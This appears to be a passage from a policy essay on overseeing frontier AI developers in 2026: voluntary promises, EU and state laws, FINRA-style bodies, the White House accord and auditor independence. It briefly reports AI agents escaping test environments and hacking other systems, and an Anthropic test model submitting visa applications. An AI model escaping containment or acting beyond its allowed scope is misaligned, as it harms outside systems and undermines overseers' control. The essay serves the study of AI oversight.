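People who distrust voluntary promises can point to several that companies weakened or abandoned when keeping them became burdensome. Anthropic dropped its guarantee, OpenAI shortened its tests, and Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons. None of them broke the law by doing so, and all remained free to make new promises. Thomas concludes that companies will keep making small sacrifices in safety until a common rule binds them all.

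Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the opposing case that if one company shows a careful practice is possible, others come under pressure to copy it. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He concedes that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

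His account of recruitment rests on his own word, but the history of safety frameworks fits it fairly well. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months, and the Seoul summit made the idea an international commitment. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Governments were also pressing for frameworks from 2023, so the companies' example only partly explains the commitment and the law. But because some companies didn't wait for the law, legislators had working documents to build on.

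A law based on voluntary practice can also keep the limits of that practice, as the American offshore drilling rules did. Under SB 53, each company still writes its own framework and can change it. Companies that helped pass one law may also try to weaken others. Calvin's list included a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, and Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

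The two accounts mostly concern different kinds of promise. Promises to write things down and let outsiders read them have lasted, and have become more demanding since 2023, but promises to stop at a fixed limit have not held up well. The delays of 2026 show that companies will sometimes stop anyway, but outsiders could not have relied on them to do so. Amodei does not seem to think that voluntary restraint is enough. In the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, he called for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies can advance.

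## Who should oversee AI developers, and with what powers?

Amodei wants laws that Anthropic cannot rewrite by itself, and a few already exist. The European Commission can order a model off the European market, and California makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and follow them. But no American agency has a standing power to examine a frontier model before release and refuse permission. Americans who want such a power disagree about whether it should go to a government agency, a body that the industry funds and helps run, or licensed private verifiers.

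### The law in December 2026

The European Commission has the widest powers over AI developers of any Western regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies that make such models must test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do it, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

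On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The AI Act has an exemption for research, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think it covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission can regulate AI products sold in Europe but not the tests that led to these hacks.

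California's SB 53 gives the state much less power. Developers must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. An earlier draft required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the usual deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban, so neither state can stop a release simply because the model is dangerous.

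China regulates research as well as products. Rules from 2023 require institutions that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up a review committee of at least seven people, at least one of them from outside the institution. Outside experts must also review certain projects, such as highly autonomous systems that could affect people's safety and models that could sway public opinion. The last category suggests that political control is one of the aims. Still, a Chinese committee can reject an experiment before it starts, which the European and American laws don't provide for. The committee's main weakness is that the institution doing the research appoints it.

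The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no special law for AI, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can use subpoenas to obtain safety records that a company would never publish. But the inquiry began after the incidents, and a deception case requires a misleading claim, so a company can protect itself from that kind of case by promising less.

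### Export controls and an unpublished framework

In 2026, the American government stopped a frontier model without a law written for the purpose. Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after its release and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

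The government can act quickly if it is alarmed. But when a company has to negotiate its way out of a restriction, it can't tell in advance which test its next model must pass, and the public can't tell whether the company fixed a danger or just had good connections.

President Trump's formal policy was gentler. In May he postponed an executive order on early access to models, and on 2 June he signed a weaker version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the signed version cut the time for government review from 90 days to 30. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough for review, and their developers then choose whether to submit them.

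Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework. Companies that were not at the briefing would have had to decide whether to volunteer for a process they had not read about. In September a coalition asked for the framework's release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. That seems right, because there are good reasons to keep a test for bioweapons knowledge secret, but much weaker ones for hiding who runs the test and what happens when a model fails it.

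### An agency that could refuse permission

In June 2026 Amodei proposed an agency, modeled on aviation regulation, that could block AI releases. The model is attractive because a manufacturer has to show that a design meets the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) standards before selling it, so the FAA does not need to prove that an airliner caused harm. The FAA can also ground the aircraft if a problem appears later. Foreign manufacturers need FAA approval too, although the agency relies on other countries' regulators for much of the work.

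An AI agency with the same power would remove the need to persuade anyone at the company. In the earlier example of the failed pathogen test, the engineer's manager could call the test too strict, but he could not release the model on Monday unless the agency agreed.

The agency would still need people who understood the tests. The FAA left most of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing partly because it lacked staff, and AI experts cost much more to hire than aircraft inspectors. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress pays civil servants.

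Political control is another problem. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets a president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. A president might therefore replace an official who refused to approve a model with someone who would approve it. A president could also use this power against a company he or she disliked.

A power over releases would also miss dangers that arise during testing, which is when the hacking incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed happened. The embedded evaluators that Amodei asked for in November would partly fix this. Openly released models are even harder to oversee. The FAA can ground an airliner, but no agency can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have copied them, so a regulator would have to make the right decision before release.

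### A FINRA for AI

Several influential people prefer a body modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Google proposed one in June, which it called a "FARO". In July Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise, and said he wanted it running by the end of the year. Bloomberg reported days later that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

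FINRA works because a broker cannot trade securities without joining. It has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. It writes rules on everything from record-keeping to how firms treat their customers, examines members, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

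FINRA can change its rules much faster than Congress can change a law. As Thomas explains, a minor amendment takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major amendment first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A similar process for AI would let an oversight body replace an outdated test almost immediately while leaving larger changes open to challenge.

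Google's and Hassabis's proposals leave out much of the machinery. Thomas complains that none of the plans for such a body explained who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding. His own version is the most detailed:

- **Membership.** Any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The supervising agency would set this threshold, because existing members might choose one that suited them.
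- **Supervision.** The supervisor would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It would approve the budget and every rule, and could punish the body for failing to enforce them.
- **Board.** Members would elect some governors, but independent governors would outnumber them by two or three.
- **Access.** Staff would audit the choice of training data, the training itself, models that only the company's employees use, and monitoring after release.
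- **Penalties.** The body would order extra tests or closer monitoring. The supervisor would concentrate on violations serious enough for large fines or the suspension of a model.

In April Thomas proposed giving every member company a seat on the board and funding the body through fees on AI companies. By July he had replaced the guaranteed seats with elected ones, which make it harder for one company to push through a rule that mostly hurts its rivals. He had also replaced the fees with a charge on companies that provide computing power, and they would pass the cost on to their customers.

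To stop the body from writing one set of rules and then doing nothing, he also proposed letting the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. Federal electricity regulators, by contrast, can order a new standard but, as Thomas notes, can't impose consequences if the industry's response is inadequate.

Foreign developers would follow the rules without voting on them. Cloud companies and resellers could offer a foreign model only after the body had certified it. Google and Hassabis agree that the rules should cover foreign models. In the long term, Google proposes that countries test their own companies' models and recognise one another's approvals.

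The company deploying an open model in the United States would be responsible for it. The company could use only models on a government register, and would have to declare that it had not weakened their safeguards. This would work reasonably well for a bank or hospital, but would do almost nothing to stop a criminal with a downloaded copy. Thomas more or less concedes this when he says that no scheme can fully solve the problem.

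### Licensed private verifiers

Under California's SB 813, a state commission would set standards and license private organisations to check whether AI companies met them. A company that passed would gain some protection from lawsuits. The bill was still pending when Thomas wrote about it in April.

Its supporters can argue that competing verifiers would find better methods than a single official body, and that companies would join voluntarily to gain protection from lawsuits. Licensing also gives the commission some control over careless verifiers. But companies would choose their own verifiers. Factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors too, and the threat of losing a certificate did not keep those auditors honest.

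If a lenient verifier passed a dangerous model, people harmed by the model might also find it harder to sue, which would leave them worse off than if there were no verifier. Thomas adds that because participation is voluntary, the bill can't stop competitors from cutting corners.

| | Aviation-style agency | Supervised industry body, in Thomas's version | Verifiers under SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
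| Who must take part | Anyone who wants to release a covered model | Every frontier developer | Nobody |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, mostly through aviation taxes in the FAA's case | Computing providers and their customers | Probably the companies seeking verification |
| Who writes the rules | The agency | The body, with a government agency's approval | A state commission |
| Access | Inspection powers set by law | The whole process, including internal use | Whatever the verifier's standards require |
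| Strongest penalty | Refusing or withdrawing permission | Suspending a model | Loss of verification and its legal benefits |
| Foreign models | Need the same approval | Need certification, with no vote for their makers | Covered only if their makers volunteer |
| Open models | Aviation offers no close parallel | Deployers may use only those on a register | Covered only if their makers volunteer |

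### What FINRA has caught and missed

FINRA punishes people far more often than any computing society does. In recent years it has barred roughly 200 people a year from the securities industry. But every American broker has to belong, so nobody can compare members with similar non-members to find out how much misconduct FINRA prevents.

A large study of FINRA's disciplinary records is not reassuring. The economists Egan, Matvos and Seru found that about 7% of financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. But the economists could do this study because FINRA keeps a public database of brokers' records, and no equivalent exists for AI developers.

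FINRA's worst failures happened under its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which it replaced in 2007 and which had also owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 the economists Christie and Schultz found that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The NASD was supposed to police these dealers, but its market depended on them. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD and made it spend $100 million on better supervision. Thomas notes that the scandal also led the SEC to require seats for the public on the boards of such bodies.

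Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a brokerage firm that the NASD and later FINRA inspected for years. In December 2008 he confessed to a fraud in which customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. FINRA said the fraud took place in his investment advice business, which it had no authority over. But in 2009 a committee of FINRA's own board concluded that its examiners had come across facts they should have pursued.

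The same committee looked at Allen Stanford, who sold $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned the NASD that the certificates might be a fraud. Some NASD staff doubted they had authority over offshore certificates, and the inquiry stalled.

Neither case shows that a government agency would have done better. The SEC had authority over Madoff's investment business and received six substantial complaints about him over 16 years, but its investigations missed the fraud. A supervisor provides a second check only if it has investigators who examine the evidence themselves.

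Thomas argues that a fraudster could hide among thousands of brokers but not among a dozen AI companies. A small membership would make a fraudulent company easier to find, but it wouldn't prevent the mistake investigators made with Madoff, whom they visited without checking his story. Both frauds also benefited from a gap between what inspectors examined and what the firm was doing. An AI overseer that could inspect only products for sale would similarly miss models that a company uses internally.

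### Would the companies capture it?

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argued against copying FINRA in a September 2026 piece for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. The main risk with any such body is regulatory capture, and one with a dozen rich members could be easier to capture than one with thousands.

An independent majority on the board offers less protection than it appears to. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If the industry governors vote together, they need to persuade only two public governors to win. With the margin of two or three seats that Thomas recommends, industry members voting together would need only two independent votes on a board of any size.

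His rule for choosing independent governors may be a bigger weakness. A candidate would need majority support from both the sitting independents and the industry's governors. This should produce governors whom companies respect, but also lets companies reject anyone they expect to be troublesome. Over several years, the independent majority could become independent only in the formal sense of having no business ties.

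AI companies would have a common interest in a weak inspectorate, because every member would save money if the body tested less and took longer to investigate. The usual reply is that the companies won't vote together. Thomas expects each to want strict enforcement of the rules that cost its rivals most, which is plausible for rules that affect companies unequally. But the chemical companies in Responsible Care were rivals too, and they never expelled a member for breaking its codes.

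Funding is a smaller worry because Congress would set minimum and maximum rates for the charge on computing providers, so a company could not threaten to stop paying after a bad inspection. The body would still get money from its members, since Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

Critics of FINRA also say that it is too secretive and has a conflict of interest in spending the fines it collects. Thomas accepts that these complaints need answers and would address them in the law creating the AI body. He is less worried about rules that keep out new companies, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. That argument is persuasive when applied to frontier developers, but less so for a small company that wants to offer customers an open model and has to pay for tests to get it on the register.

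American courts might also limit how quickly a private body could act. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If an AI body had to wait for its supervisor before suspending a model, it would lose much of the speed that makes it attractive. Congress could solve this by giving the supervisor its own emergency power to suspend a model.

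Supporters of the industry body have a good reply: government agencies are not immune to capture or neglect either. A federal regulator oversaw American offshore drilling, but the oil companies' trade association still shaped the rules. Thomas also admits that, in theory, Congress could give an ordinary agency high salaries, fees from industry and faster procedures. He thinks the industry body is the practical choice because Congress has never combined those features in an agency.

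Congress created the PCAOB, the board that inspects audit firms, after Enron. The board has its own fee income and sets its own pay, but the firms it inspects have no elected seats on it. By law, only two of its five members may be accountants. Congress could set up a similar inspector for AI and keep frontier developers off its board entirely.

The drawback would be weaker protection from politicians, as the SEC's recent removal of the PCAOB's members shows. A board whose members the president could not remove should be more stable, but under Thomas's plan the industry would have half the say in choosing them. A board that officials can't replace has some appeal while government policy favours light rules, but it would have less if the industry's candidates had already filled it.

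### The White House accord

In the end the administration chose something much weaker than any of these designs. The heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino reports that the two-page text sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
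2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company responds.

This is a sensible structure, similar to the one large companies use for their accounts. By covering training as well as release, it goes further than a rule about products on the market. But it creates no legal requirement. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop their own models, are not among the six.

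On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton knows the FINRA model well because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". One leader, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government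 about breaches and hacks. The task force also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks.

The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Officials can still back up a warning with subpoenas, contracts and export controls, as Anthropic learned with Fable 5, but the warning leaves a company guessing what counts as late.

### Auditors by the end of December

On 3 December the task force met the six companies again and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the commitments the White House published that evening. SpaceX appears in place of xAI, which it now owns. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and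 aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

Each company picks and pays its own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real, and two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

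The auditors' contracts will therefore largely determine what they see. An auditor could read the engineer's full test records and interview her alone, or could confirm only that her company has a written procedure for testing. Either way, the auditor might report that the controls are working. Responsible Care's auditors took an approach much like the second, with no clear benefit.

The deadlines are in an unhelpful order. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditor to check, and each company writes its own standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

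After a bad finding, the report goes to the board committee responsible for making sure the company fixes the problem. The accord gives no official the power to fine the company or delay a model over an audit finding. The committee could delay a release if its members were willing to confront the chief executive, but OpenAI's directors had more formal power in 2023 and most of them lost their seats. The FTC could still use a failed audit as evidence if a company had told customers that its safeguards worked.

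### Who audits the auditors?

Anthropic had already shown how awkward it is for a company to pay for its own independent oversight. In September it agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success, because in December 2025 the two announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Since 2002, partly because of the Enron scandal, American law has restricted the consulting that accountants can sell to companies they audit.

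Nonprofit evaluators have different conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations including METR, published an open letter on how evaluators should work inside AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of these organisations share donors and personnel with one another and with the industry. The head of one organisation, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

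The Forum has written rules on independence, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in them. The employment check misses people who recently left the company, used to consult for it or have a job offer from it. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor owns them, but the rules do not expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling them. The rules also cannot remove evaluators' fear that a harsh report will end their access.

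Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling these evaluations "clearly captured", since METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. The job offers are a more serious problem. AI companies pay extremely well and want to hire the people who are qualified to examine a frontier model. Under American law, an accounting firm generally can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked for that firm on the company's audit within the previous year. A similar waiting period for AI evaluators would be a partial remedy, but it would need to cover technical jobs as well.

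Better rules on conflicts of interest would not make the tests more reliable. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An honest auditor may have to say that nobody knows how to check some of a company's claims. A company that can choose its auditor will be tempted to look for one who sounds more certain.

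The task force could improve the auditor agreement before anyone passes a law. The six companies could pay into a common fund and let CAISI assign the auditors, much as in the Gujarat experiment. The main benefit is that companies could no longer dismiss auditors they disliked. CAISI could also repeat a sample of the tests, and the companies could agree to send every bad finding to the government and their boards at the same time.

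These changes would make the reports more trustworthy, but a company could still release the model. Only Congress can create a dependable power to stop the release. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) could provide a basis for that power, since it has sections on CAISI and on independent verification. Thomas suggests that the president could meanwhile use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version of his industry body, and that federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that followed its standards. That would give companies some financial incentive to comply, much as NIH's grants did for the biologists, but it would have less influence on a company that could afford to lose the government as a customer.
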